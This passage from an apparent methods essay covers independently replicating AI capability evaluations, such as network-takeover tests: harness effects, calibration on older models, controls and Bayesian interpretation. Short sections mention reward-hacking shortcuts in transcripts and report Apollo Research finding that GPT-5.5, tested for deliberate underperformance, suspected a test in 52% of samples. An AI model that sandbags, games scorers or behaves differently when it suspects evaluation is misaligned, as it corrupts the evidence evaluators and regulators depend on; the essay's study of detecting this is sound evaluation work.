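| Gain from A to C | 30 points | 30 points | 28 points | 5 points |

With no interaction or a small one, the outsider finds the same ranking and almost the same trend as the developer, though every score is much lower. With a large interaction, model B overtakes model C and most of the progress disappears. The outsider's absolute scores are wrong in all three columns. If the developer had set a danger threshold at 40%, model C would be above it on the developer's harness and below it on the outsider's, regardless of the size of the interaction.

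With 50 independent attempts, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 7 points, so an interaction of 2 points is too small to detect from one such run per pairing. Detecting it requires repeated runs of each pairing.

The equation is also inaccurate near 0% and 100%. A harness can't take 15 points from a model that scores 10%, so an interaction appears there even if the harness handicaps every model in the same way. Adding the effects on a log-odds scale, which has no floor or ceiling, reduces this problem. But changing the scale can't recover the missing information if every model scores zero, so an outsider's test needs tasks that only some models can do.

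### How large the interaction is in practice

HAL's results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, closely resemble the invented table. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports scores with SWE-Agent, which is a specialized harness, and with a general-purpose harness. Switching from SWE-Agent to the general-purpose harness lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Sonnet's lead stayed at 22 points. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, about 14 more than the other two. A reader who knew only the general-purpose scores would have greatly underestimated how all three models scored with SWE-Agent, but would have had the gap between Sonnet and GPT-5 right.

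The most direct estimate comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran five models with five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for another 12%, and noise for 18%. The shares varied a lot by task, and on questions about long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40% of the variation.

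Much of that variation came from whether a run produced an answer at all. On the two kinds of task where Wang and colleagues could measure this, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed between harnesses by as much as 54 points. On questions that a model had answered with every harness, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A replicator can count missing answers without knowing anything about the developer's harness, and can often fix the cause.

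Models also matter more than harnesses in larger collections of tests. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models and four harnesses over many benchmarks. The best and worst models differed by an estimated 45 points, and the best and worst harnesses by 9 points. The calculation had no interaction term, so it describes only the average effect of each harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributes 2.7% of the variation in the outcomes of single attempts to the model and 0.3% to the harness. Both shares are small because most of the variation comes from the task and from chance.

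Liu and Han asked whether changing the harness alters more outcomes than rerunning the same test. They ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses. On 45 hard tasks, an unchanged rerun flipped a median of 13% of results between pass and fail. Changing the harness also flipped 13%, while changing the model flipped 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, run with four models, they could rule out a difference between harnesses of more than 5 points in eight of twelve pairwise comparisons.

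The exceptions depended on which model was paired with which harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set, probably because it did not ask the model to continue when a long reply hit the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of those same harnesses on the hard tasks. An outsider who had tested OpenCode on only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

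Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, found a similar pattern on 274 office and software tasks with ten models and seven harnesses. For nine of the models, scores with the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The gap was 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 with OpenCode but 25.9 with Goose, whose tools it often called incorrectly. Applying the equation above to the published scores attributes 51% of the variation to the model, 11% to the harness, and 38% to the interaction and noise together, which can't be separated because Yao and colleagues ran each pairing only once per task. Without Qwen3.8-27B, that last share falls to 17%, so one badly matched model can account for much of the apparent interaction.

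The rankings in *Harness-Bench* are stable only where the models' scores are far apart. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with six of the seven harnesses. Kimi-K3 was ninth of ten with Claude Code but third with Hermes, because most of the models in between scored within a few points of one another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also found that the ranking of three models depended on the harness, but it used only 15 tasks with one attempt at each, so two or three lucky results could explain that.

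These experiments probably understate the mismatch between a private harness and an outsider's. Most of them compared mature, widely used products, and a harness written in a week is more likely to have the kind of fault that hurt Qwen3.8-27B. None of them used attack tasks or dangerous biology, so the size of the interaction in those areas is uncertain.

For cyber attack, the best evidence concerns token budgets. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple harness, which understates what they can do but keeps results comparable over time. Larger budgets help recent models more than older ones, so two evaluators with different limits may agree that newer models are better at attacking networks but disagree about how fast they are improving. The evaluator with the tighter limit will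 tend to measure slower progress.

In the network example, the gap between 30% and 12% is larger than the differences between mature harnesses for most models, but much smaller than the worst mismatch in *Harness-Bench*. Before disputing the developer's figure, the outsider should check the failed runs for rejected tool calls, overflowing records and missing answers.

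## Designing a conceptual replication with independent tooling

An outsider who has access to the new model and a precise version of the claim, but doesn't expect to get the developer's tooling, has to build their own networks, harness and scorer. The nine steps below make the result easier to interpret. The outsider should finish the first seven before running the new model on any task that counts toward the result, because seeing the model's score can bias every later decision.

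No established standard fully covers how to design a conceptual replication with independent tooling. The closest is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. It doesn't cover how to build new tests and mostly leaves out *agentic* tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, but much of its advice still applies.

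### 1. Fix the model version

An outside replicator should record the exact model version, its reasoning setting, the active safeguards and the provider serving it. Otherwise a difference in scores might come from the model rather than the test. The provider matters most for open-weight models, which many companies host. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example by storing its weights at lower precision or accepting shorter inputs.

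The outsider can run a few public tasks with published scores at the start and end of the study. A large gap between the first results and the published scores suggests a different or degraded version of the model, or a mistake in the setup. If the outsider's scores change between the start and end by more than chance would explain, the provider has probably changed something.

### 2. Write down the construct and list what the new test changes

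In the network example, the construct could be defined as "gaining administrator access to a company network, starting from one employee's login". The definition is still too loose if two security experts read it and disagree about whether a particular task belongs in the test. Alongside the definition, the outsider lists every difference from the developer's test and marks as unknown whatever the developer has not disclosed.

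A renewed test's independence depends on whether it reaches its result by a different causal route, not on how many features have changed. *The role of replication studies in theory building* (Irvine, 2021) criticizes schemes that count such changes. An outsider could rename every machine, switch operating systems and write a new harness, but if the model still gets in through an unpatched server, it needs much the same skill. Replacing the unpatched server with a reused password would test a different skill, even though it is only one change.

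Psychologists have measured how much such design choices matter. For *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (2020), Landy, Jia and colleagues collected five then-unpublished findings on moral judgement, negotiation and prejudice. They recruited 15 teams, up to 13 of which designed a short online study for each finding. The teams didn't know the original methods or results and received only a neutral question, such as whether extreme first offers make a negotiator more trusted, less trusted or neither. With the five originals, this made 64 sets of materials. The researchers then randomly assigned more than 15,000 people, in two separate samples, to different versions of the studies.

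For four of the five questions, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. The same happened for three of the five in the second sample. The narrowest range of effects was −0.37 to 0.26 standard deviations. All versions drew on the same pool of participants, so differences between people can't explain the variation, and chance accounted for at most about a quarter of it.

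One of the original studies found that people admit to automatic prejudice when asked directly. Its questions contained hedges such as "sometimes", which may have made it easier to agree. Across all the teams' questions, the average effect was zero. Similarly, a developer's prompt that hints at where to look could raise a network score, and an outsider who writes a plainer prompt would not know why their score is lower.

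Scores can differ even when evaluators use the same test. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) tested one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the American institute measured 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The three compared code and records and traced the gap to how the software extracted the answer from the model's reply and how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. An outsider's list of changes should therefore include details as small as answer extraction and token limits.

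### 3. Build or choose tasks at matching difficulty

The outsider's networks should be about as hard as the developer's, because a test can't be used to compare models if they all score near 0% or all score near 100%.

Tasks of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the network's third joint exercise, which used two public sets of capture-the-flag puzzles. With the standard prompt, the two models tested succeeded in 67.5% and 56.5% of attempts on Intercode, but only 10.5% and 8.2% on Cybench. The choice of puzzle set affected success more than the choice of model or any setting the institutes varied.

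An outside evaluator can't compare their test networks directly with the developer's, but can match whatever details the model report gives, such as the number of machines or the time a professional needs. They can then try the draft networks on two or three older models and keep a mix that some of those models can solve. They must not use the new model to choose tasks, because dropping the networks it fails would raise its score.

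If the outsider uses public tasks, OpenAI suggests testing whether the model can reproduce details of a task before starting to solve it.

### 4. Elicit as hard as the original plausibly did, and record the budget curve

An outsider who spends an afternoon on a harness may only show that the harness is poor. The institutes' 2024 exercise suggests how much extra effort can help. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the American institute measured a score of 82.7 out of 100 after having the model reason step by step and spending extra time improving the instructions. Singapore measured 77.5 with basic instructions and four worked examples, and the UK measured 73.3 with basic instructions and no examples.

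Improving a harness on the same tasks that produce the final score inflates that score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Ten networks would leave only two or three for the final score, so the outsider needs to build more. If scores fall sharply from the tuning set to the final set, the harness fits the tuning tasks too closely.

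Running a widely used harness is a sensible minimum for a conceptual replication. OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline with Codex, and gives them specific advice on elicitation. If an evaluator's own harness scores below that baseline, the harness needs more work.

The outsider should also report how the score rises with the token limit. Seah and colleagues did this without rerunning the test at each limit. They recorded how many tokens each run had used, then counted it as a success at a lower limit only if it had succeeded within that limit. A run that succeeded after 400,000 tokens counts as a failure at 300,000 and a success at 500,000. The method assumes that a model wouldn't have worked differently under a tighter limit, which may be false if the harness shows it how many tokens remain.

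In that exercise the curves flattened before 1 million tokens. Doubling one model's limit from 2.5 million tokens barely changed its success rate on Cybench, although the model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. The outsider should therefore judge the budget by whether the curve has flattened, not by how often runs hit the limit. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score is only a lower bound.

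### 5. Include positive and negative controls

A positive control shows that the test can register a success. The simplest is a script that carries out the intended attack using the same machines, tools and scorer as the model. If the script fails, the model's failures are not evidence that it lacks the capability. An older model that can already solve some of the tasks can serve as a second control, which also tests the prompts and how the harness passes commands.

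Seah and colleagues describe faults that a scripted solution would have exposed. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle required a download that the virtual machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Many of these tasks could still be solved another way, so the true success rates are uncertain.

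A negative control checks that the test doesn't register a success where there is none. The outsider could copy a network, repair every planted weakness and let the model attack it. If the scorer reports a takeover, either the scorer is wrong or the model has found a way in that the designers missed, and someone has to read the record to find out which.

### 6. Calibrate on older models with published scores

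Even with careful matching, the outsider's test will be harder or easier than the developer's. The outsider can measure the difference by running older models on the new test, if those models are still available and the developer has published their scores on the original suite.

Irvine describes the same reasoning in research on poverty. One measure counts people whose income falls below a threshold, while another counts people who can't afford a customary way of life and is thought to miss poverty among the old. Once researchers allow for that error, the two measures identify similar groups as at risk. Researchers can therefore use imperfect measures to check each other if they know roughly how each one errs.

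In the network example, suppose the developer made 50 attempts with each of five older models and the outsider made 200. All the numbers are invented.

| Older model | Developer's suite | Outsider's suite |
|---|---|---|
| P | 6% | 4% |
| Q | 12% | 3% |
| R | 18% | 10% |
| S | 26% | 9% |
| T | 38% | 19% |

The least-squares line through these points is:

outsider's score = −0.5 + 0.47 × developer's score

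The developer reports 30% for the new model, so the line predicts about 14% on the outsider's suite. The points lie some distance from the line, with a residual standard deviation of 2.7 points, so the prediction needs an interval:

13.7 ± 3.18 × 2.7 × √(1 + 1/5 + (30 − 20)²/624) ≈ 13.7 ± 10

Here 3.18 is the multiplier for a 95% interval with five points, 20 is the average of the developer's five scores, and 624 is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The interval runs from about 4% to 24%.

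The outsider measures 12% for the new model, which is inside the interval. The 18-point gap from the published 30% is about what the older models' results suggest, so the two scores agree, but only weakly, because 12% would also have been compatible with a published score of 10% or 38%. With ten older models, spread out and scattered in the same way, the interval would shrink to about 7–20%, and 12% would no longer be compatible with a published 10%.

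The line is unreliable in several situations:

- Scores bunch near 0% or 100%. If all five older models had scored between 95% and 99% on the developer's suite, their differences would be mostly noise and the slope would mean little.
- The new model lies outside the fitted range. This is common, because developers usually publish results for their strongest model yet. For a published 60%, the formula gives 28%, with an interval from 11% to 45%, and even that assumes the line stays straight beyond 38%.
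- The new model suits one harness unusually badly. Such mismatches have cost some models tens of points, and a line fitted to other models can't predict them.
- The developer changed its harness, budget or scoring between models. The older scores then describe a different test.

### 7. Fix in advance what counts as agreement

Two scores are almost never identical, so someone has to decide how large a gap still counts as agreement. Irvine cites the psychologist Paul Meehl's point that a meaningful comparison requires a way to set tolerances beforehand. Without one, outsiders can call the same gap small or large depending on whether they hope to confirm or refute the claim.

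Landy and colleagues show how much the replication rate depends on the criterion for success. When they repeated all 64 studies with new participants, 51 effects (80%) had the same direction as the originals, but only 42 (66%) did not differ significantly from them in size. The correlation between the old and new effects was 0.92. They had registered several criteria in advance, so readers can see the result under each one, whereas a team that chose its criterion afterwards could have reported whichever number it preferred.

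For the network test, the outsider could publish this rule before running the new model: "We will report agreement if the score falls within the 95% calibration interval and disagreement if it falls outside. We will report an inconclusive result if a control fails or fewer than 150 attempts are usable." They could also cap the interval's width. With a cap of 15 points, the five-model calibration above would give an inconclusive result whatever the new model scored, because its interval is 20 points wide.

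The plan should also cover debugging. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes found the fault in Singapore's GSM8K run because the scores differed. If a fault had brought the scores closer together, nobody would have had that reason to look for it. Evaluators who stop debugging as soon as their results match are likely to overstate agreement. The outsider should search for faults equally hard whether or not the results match, and should publish scores from before and after any correction, as the network did.

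### 8. Read transcripts for reward hacking and refusals

The outsider should use the transcript, the full record of a run, to classify each run as a genuine success, a success through a shortcut, a refusal, an environment fault or a genuine failure. They should apply the same rules to the older models. If they remove shortcuts only from the new model's score, the calibration line no longer applies to it. Ideally, reviewers should not know which model produced a transcript.

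Failed attempts need as much attention as successful ones. In the third joint exercise, one model gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts, while the other did so in fewer than 10% and tended to repeat itself until its tokens ran out. These patterns may point to prompts or control logic that the outsider can improve before the final runs.

If there are too many transcripts to read, software can search for typical refusal phrases, or another model can flag suspicious runs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises checking such flags against human judgement on a representative sample. Frequent disagreement between human reviewers suggests that the categories are too vague to support a corrected score.

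Some problems may not show in a model's actions. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance, it also read the model's reasoning. According to OpenAI, Apollo found signs that the model suspected a test in 52% of the samples, compared with none in the control condition. This makes the model's correct answers harder to interpret. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning records. An outsider without such access can examine only the model's commands and replies.

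### 9. Use more than one team

One team's test reflects one set of design choices. When Landy and colleagues used the original materials, all five findings held up. Across all the teams' designs, only two held up. Extreme first offers reduced trust (an average effect of 0.82 standard deviations), and people morally praised someone who keeps working without needing the money (0.29). The average effect for the other three was negligible. For any of the five, a single team's result could have depended on which team ran the test.

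The identity of the team did not predict the size of the effects, so choosing the best team would not have solved this. Leaving out the 18 sets of materials that independent scientists rated least informative also barely changed the overall results. But 141 scientists who saw only the materials and sample sizes predicted the effects fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 between their average forecasts and the results. Asking uninvolved experts to predict scores from the draft tasks could therefore be an easy way to spot a design that is likely to give an unusual result.

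AI tests may vary less than these questionnaires, since a takeover is easier to define than moral praise. No comparable experiment has yet measured how much independently designed network tests would differ. Until one does, using two or three teams is much better than using one, because a single test can't show how much results vary between designs.

The teams should work separately, without knowing the developer's score for the new model. A coordinator can hold that score and do the calibration. For a claim about a typical score, the coordinator looks at the average and spread of the teams' results. For an existence claim or a below-threshold claim, the best valid result from any team matters most.

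### Independent in what respect?

A report that calls a test "independent" may mean any of four things.

| Question | Risk if the developer does it | What a reader should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the test? | The new test may repeat the original's mistakes, such as an answer left in an open folder | Who wrote the tasks and harness, and whether they had seen the originals |
| Who runs it? | The developer can choose the model version, the number of attempts and which runs to keep | Complete records of every run, including abandoned ones |
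| Who scores it? | Ambiguous runs may be counted in the developer's favour | A second scorer who does not know the model or the expected result |
| Who pays? | An evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason to search less hard or soften the report | Fees, free tokens, and any power to delay or block publication |

Few evaluations are independent in all four respects. Even METR, which was not paid for its assessment of Anthropic, used free tokens from the company. How much each kind of independence matters depends on the claim. It hardly matters who paid for an evaluation that produces a published attack anyone can check. But payment and control over the design matter a great deal when an evaluator reports that no attack worked, because readers have to trust that it searched hard.

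Teams also need to be independent of one another. Three institutes ran the cyber tests in the third joint exercise, but they used the same puzzle sets, so a wrong file name in the instructions could mislead the models in all their runs. A shared scorer causes the same problem, since two teams may agree because they share its errors. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) already aimed to compare AI graders with human ones in its second joint exercise, held in February 2025. In the Farsi part of the third exercise, which tested for fraud and leaks of private data, two AI judges disagreed with human annotators in 22% and 27% of cases.

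## Working out what agreement or disagreement shows

Psychologists have argued for more than a decade about how much the result of an outsider's new test should change belief in the original claim. Their disagreement depends on a few probabilities, and an AI evaluator can roughly estimate most of them when testing a developer's claim.

### Failures that people explain away

Pashler and Harris (2012), in *Is the Replicability Crisis Overblown?*, argue that psychology needs direct replications even though it already has many conceptual ones, which some colleagues thought left little need for them. When a researcher repeats a published procedure and finds nothing, the result is evidence against the published finding. But if the researcher changed the procedure, they can always decide that the new one was a bad test, and may never publish the failure, while successes get published as further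 support. If researchers behave this way, conceptual replications can only confirm claims, and correcting errors requires direct replications.

If a model takes over no networks in an outsider's own harness, the outsider can also blame the harness, and the developer will do so if the outsider doesn't. This explanation is often correct, since a badly matched harness can lower a model's score by tens of points.

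### Flaws that repetition preserves

Crandall and Sherman take the other side, arguing that any experiment tests an idea and a method together, and that repeating the method can't separate them. One of their examples is a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. People who had chosen between two items seemed to like the chosen one more afterwards and the rejected one less. Researchers repeated the experiment for decades, even with monkeys, and kept getting the same result. In 2010 Chen and Risen pointed out a flaw, copied in all the direct replications, that had undermined the random assignment of participants to groups.

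In a 1961 master's thesis, James Stoner found that people supported riskier choices after discussing them in a group. Dozens of psychologists studied this "risky shift" over the next decade, many of them using Stoner's materials, which happened to favour risk. In 1969 Moscovici and Zavalloni used different materials and found that discussion pushes a group further in whichever direction it already leans. A developer's ten test networks could mislead in the same way. If all of them have an unpatched server, rerunning the test will keep seeming to confirm that the model can take over networks, when it may only be good at exploiting unpatched servers.

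Crandall and Sherman also point out that repetition often fails to persuade sceptics. In the 1670s Ole Rømer timed the eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons and worked out that light travels at a finite speed. He repeated the observations for years, but critics such as the astronomer Giovanni Cassini kept offering other explanations. Agreement came after James Bradley used a different method in the 1720s, calculating a similar speed from how the stars appear to shift as the Earth moves.

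They do accept that direct replication is essential when a decision depends on one particular procedure, such as a form of psychotherapy. The same applies in AI if a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model scores 40% on the developer's own network test. The score on that test then matters in itself, regardless of how well it predicts performance on other networks.

### Who may blame the method?

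In their reply, Zwaan and colleagues mainly defend direct replication. Its critics think each conceptual replication adds support for a theory, and assume that nobody could build up a large body of support from flawed studies. Zwaan and colleagues think psychologists have done this several times. With small samples, flexible analyses and journals that preferred positive results, researchers produced dozens or even hundreds of supporting studies for some effects. These effects then appeared to collapse when others repeated the key experiments or corrected for unpublished failures. Zwaan and colleagues would therefore check that a finding is repeatable before anyone varies the method.

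They also consider a direct failure harder to dismiss, because the original authors, reviewers and editors all accepted the method before publication. Irvine objects that this assumes the method is valid, which is often what is in doubt. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault showed that air thermometers agreed with one another better than mercury ones did, but he recognized that this didn't prove they measured temperature correctly. The argument from prior approval is even weaker for a private AI test that no outsider has reviewed.

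Crandall and Sherman answer the charge that failed conceptual replications are easy to explain away by pointing out that people explain away failed direct replications too, as Strack did when he blamed the cameras in the smiling study. They want anyone who blames a hidden difference to test whether it matters. They also ask researchers to pilot new methods, check that each manipulation worked as intended, and publish failed conceptual replications. In an AI evaluation, a positive control serves the same purpose as a manipulation check because it removes one excuse for a failure.

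One of Zwaan and colleagues' arguments doesn't carry over to AI. They argue that if an effect appears only under a delicate combination of conditions that nobody understands, the original researchers were no more likely than the replicators to find that combination by luck. But a developer doesn't have to rely on luck, because it may have spent months adjusting its harness until the model succeeded. An outsider's failure after two weeks of work is therefore much less surprising.

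### Does the distinction hold at all?

The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks the dispute over whether direct or conceptual replication is better rests on a confusion. *What Is a Replication?* (2020) divides an experiment into units (usually people), treatments, measurements and a setting. Researchers may treat any of these as fixed or as a sample from a wider population. Drawing a new sample from the same population is a replication, and it tests whether the experiment is reliable. Changing something fixed is an extension. On this account, the term "conceptual replication" doesn't describe anything, and the dispute should end.

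The account helps with the ten networks. If the developer meant them as a sample of company networks with 20 to 50 machines, testing the model on ten new networks of that kind is a replication. If the claim was only about the original ten, it is an extension. The account works less well for harnesses, because a capability claim concerns the best feasible harness, and a random sample shows how a model does with a typical one.

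Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021) reply in *Discussion* that Machery's account of the purpose and types of replication adds little to existing accounts and is too restrictive about what people may generalize from replications. Matarese argues in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication* that there are good reasons to keep the distinction between direct and conceptual replication. Whichever term an outsider prefers, readers need to know what changed and which population the claim covers.

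In *Why Replication Is Overrated*, Feest (2019) raises a more troubling objection to both direct and conceptual replication. In 1993 Rauscher, Shaw and Ky reported that listening to a Mozart sonata improved people's spatial reasoning. Repeating the experiment exactly could show that the effect was real, but not whether Mozart was responsible. Critics suspected that the sonata worked because it was upbeat and put people in a good mood. Other researchers failed to find the effect with different tests of reasoning, and Rauscher then narrowed the claim to the kind of spatial reasoning that the original test measured. Feest argues that nobody can say whether those researchers refuted the original claim or measured something else without already knowing whether both tests measure the same ability, which is what the research was supposed to find out.

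Replication is still useful despite this difficulty. If researchers state in advance that two tests should agree, and the tests then disagree, they have learned that some assumption was wrong. Feest would prefer that researchers look directly for systematic errors, for example by testing whether cheerful music by someone else has the same effect. That is good advice, but it too requires a result stable enough to investigate. When the tooling is private, the developer can block access to the folder containing the answer and see whether the score drops, but an outsider without the test can't.

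### Putting both sides into one calculation

Earp and Trafimow ask how a failed replication should affect belief in the original result. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an answer for a given set of inputs. The inputs below are all invented to show how the arguments fit together.

The claim is that the model can take over company networks of a stated kind. A reader who has seen the developer's positive report thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. With these even odds, the theorem reduces to a simple form:

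belief after a success = P(success if true) / [P(success if true) + P(success if false)]

The formula for a failure is the same, with the chances of failure in place of the chances of success.

The first case is a conceptual test in which the outsider's harness has a 0.6 chance of bringing out the ability if the claim is true. If the claim is false, there is still a 0.05 chance of an apparent success, perhaps because of a fault in the outsider's scorer.

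- After a success: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05) = 0.92
- After a failure: 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.95) = 0.30

A weak harness might have only a 0.2 chance of bringing out an ability the model really has. A failure then lowers the probability that the model has the ability only from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95) = 0.46. Pashler and Harris's complaint is correct in this case. A researcher is right to dismiss such a failure, and the mistake was running a test whose failure would provide so little evidence.

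In a direct test, the outsider reruns the developer's own tooling. If the claim is true, the rerun has a 0.95 chance of succeeding again. If the claim is false, there is a 0.6 chance that the developer's result came from a repeatable flaw, such as the open folder, which will produce a success every time. There is a 0.4 chance that it came from luck, which has a 0.05 chance of recurring.

- Chance of success if the claim is false: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62
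- After a success: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.62) = 0.61
- After a failure: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.38) = 0.12

Crandall and Sherman are right that a successful conceptual replication is much stronger evidence for the claim than a successful direct one. But Pashler and Harris are also right that a failed direct replication counts against the claim much more than a failed conceptual one.

The table shows what happens when one input changes.

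| Test | Chance of success if claim true | Chance of success if claim false | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Conceptual, weak harness | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Conceptual, lax scorer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Direct, repeatable flaw likely (0.6) | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Direct, repeatable flaw unlikely (0.2) | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

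Interpreting a failure in a conceptual replication depends mostly on the quality of the harness, while interpreting a success depends more on how often the test reports false successes, which is why negative controls and transcript reading matter. For a success in a direct replication, the main consideration is the chance of a flaw that recurs when the evaluation is rerun. An inspector who has looked for such flaws inside the company can lower that chance, which makes a later direct replication more informative.

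The starting odds matter too. Pashler and Harris warn against assuming that a 5% false-positive rate limits how many published findings are wrong, and the same mistake is possible here. If only one in ten claims like the developer's were true, a conceptual success would raise belief to 0.57, not 0.92, even though the false-success rate would still be 0.05.

*How can we make sound replication decisions* (2025) treats replication as a choice about where to spend limited time, money and energy. The calculation can help with that choice. With even starting odds, a test changes belief on average by half the difference between its chance of success if the claim is true and its chance if the claim is false. This average change is 0.275 for the conceptual test, 0.165 for the direct test and 0.075 for the conceptual test with a weak harness. An outsider who could get the developer's tooling should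 build a new test first only if they think it has better than about a 0.38 chance of succeeding when the claim is true. Otherwise they will learn more from rerunning the original test.

### Reversing it for a below-threshold claim

The claim could instead be that the model *cannot* take over such networks at more than a stated rate. If we again start from even odds and the outsider runs the same test, a null result, meaning no success above the threshold, supports the claim.

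- After a null result: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.4) = 0.70
- After a null result with the weak harness: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8) = 0.54
- After a success: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.6) = 0.08

The remaining 0.08 reflects the possibility that the success isn't genuine. If reviewers read the transcripts and cut the chance of a false success from 0.05 to 0.005, belief in the claim falls below 0.01. A single valid success therefore nearly refutes a claim that a model is below the threshold. A null result of the same quality leaves a 30% chance that the claim is wrong, which would be a lot of doubt for a decision to release a model.

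If three separate teams with good harnesses failed independently, their null results would raise belief that the ability is absent to 0.93. But teams read the same papers and use the same public harnesses. If the model needs some technique that none of them knows, all three will fail together, and belief should stay near 0.70. Rerunning the developer's own test helps even less, because a harness that was too weak to find the ability the first time will most likely miss it again.

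### Selective reporting

The figure of 0.92 holds only if the reader would have heard about the result either way. If ten groups test the claim independently, and those that fail blame their harnesses and publish nothing, one published success shows only that at least one of the ten attempts succeeded.

- Chance of at least one success if the claim is true: 1 − 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 1.00
- Chance of at least one success if the claim is false: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40
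- Belief after the published success: 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.40) ≈ 0.71

The published test itself is no worse, but it is now much weaker evidence, because ten attempts would often produce a success even if the claim were false. Unreliable findings accumulate in the same way as more such successes are published, a problem Zwaan and colleagues compare to building a wall from bad bricks.

The unpublished results might change the conclusion completely. If the other nine attempts all failed, each failure multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, while the success multiplies them by 0.6/0.05, or 12. Belief drops to about 0.005. But if all ten groups had weak harnesses, a true claim would also produce roughly one success in ten, and belief ends at 0.46. A reader therefore needs to know how many groups tried and how good their harnesses were.

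Crandall and Sherman want failed conceptual replications published partly for this reason. AI evaluators could go further by registering each test before running it, so readers can count any that went unreported.

Checking a published success offers some protection even when nobody knows about the failures. If careful review cuts the chance of a false success to 0.005 per attempt, one published success out of ten attempts gives a 0.95 probability that the model has the ability, instead of 0.71. When anyone can test the model's output, such as a working attack on a public program, the hidden failures hardly matter, because the attack works however many other attempts failed. The failures are still useful evidence that the ability is hard to bring out.

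### When varied evidence is stronger

Crandall and Sherman quote Paul Meehl's remark that scientists are more impressed by two replications in each of six very different settings than by twelve replications of one experiment. The invented numbers show the same pattern. Two successful reruns of the developer's test leave belief at 0.60, no higher than after one, because a repeatable flaw would have produced both successes. One successful rerun plus one successful conceptual replication gives 0.95, and two successful conceptual replications with unrelated faults give 0.99.

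Philosophers call the general idea the *variety-of-evidence thesis*. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* defines it as the claim that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. This isn't always true, even though it sounds obvious.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, studied how scientists can confirm a hypothesis with instruments they don't fully trust. They compared repeating one measurement, measuring different consequences of the hypothesis, finding theoretical reasons to trust the instrument, and calibrating it. A hypothesis can sometimes gain more support from one instrument than from several independent ones, as Hartmann and Bovens (2001) had noted in a preprint.

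Suppose each instrument has a 0.2 chance of being reliable. A reliable instrument always gives the right answer, while an unreliable one answers at random and reports a positive 20% of the time, whatever the truth. The starting odds are even, and two positive reports come in.

- Both from one instrument: (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2²) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.2²) = 0.232 / 0.264 = 0.88
- One each from two instruments: (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)² / [(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)² + (0.8 × 0.2)²] = 0.1296 / 0.1552 = 0.84

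Two positives in a row from the same instrument suggest that it is reliable, because an instrument that gave random results would rarely produce them. Two positives from different instruments are weaker evidence that either is reliable.

Claveau (2013) traces the surprise to the assumption that unreliable instruments answer at random, but many are biased and give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose that in the example an unreliable instrument has a 0.2 chance of being stuck on "positive" and is otherwise stuck on "negative". Two positives from one instrument then give only 0.36 / 0.52 = 0.69, the same as a single positive. One positive from each of two instruments still gives 0.84, so using different instruments again provides stronger evidence.

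In AI evaluations, a scorer that crashes now and then is close to random, and rerunning the same test is a sensible way to find out whether it can be trusted. But an answer left in a folder, a task the model saw in training or a scorer that accepts incomplete attacks will skew the result in the same direction every time. These faults are harder to notice and more like Claveau's stuck instruments, so an outsider usually learns more from a different test than from another rerun.

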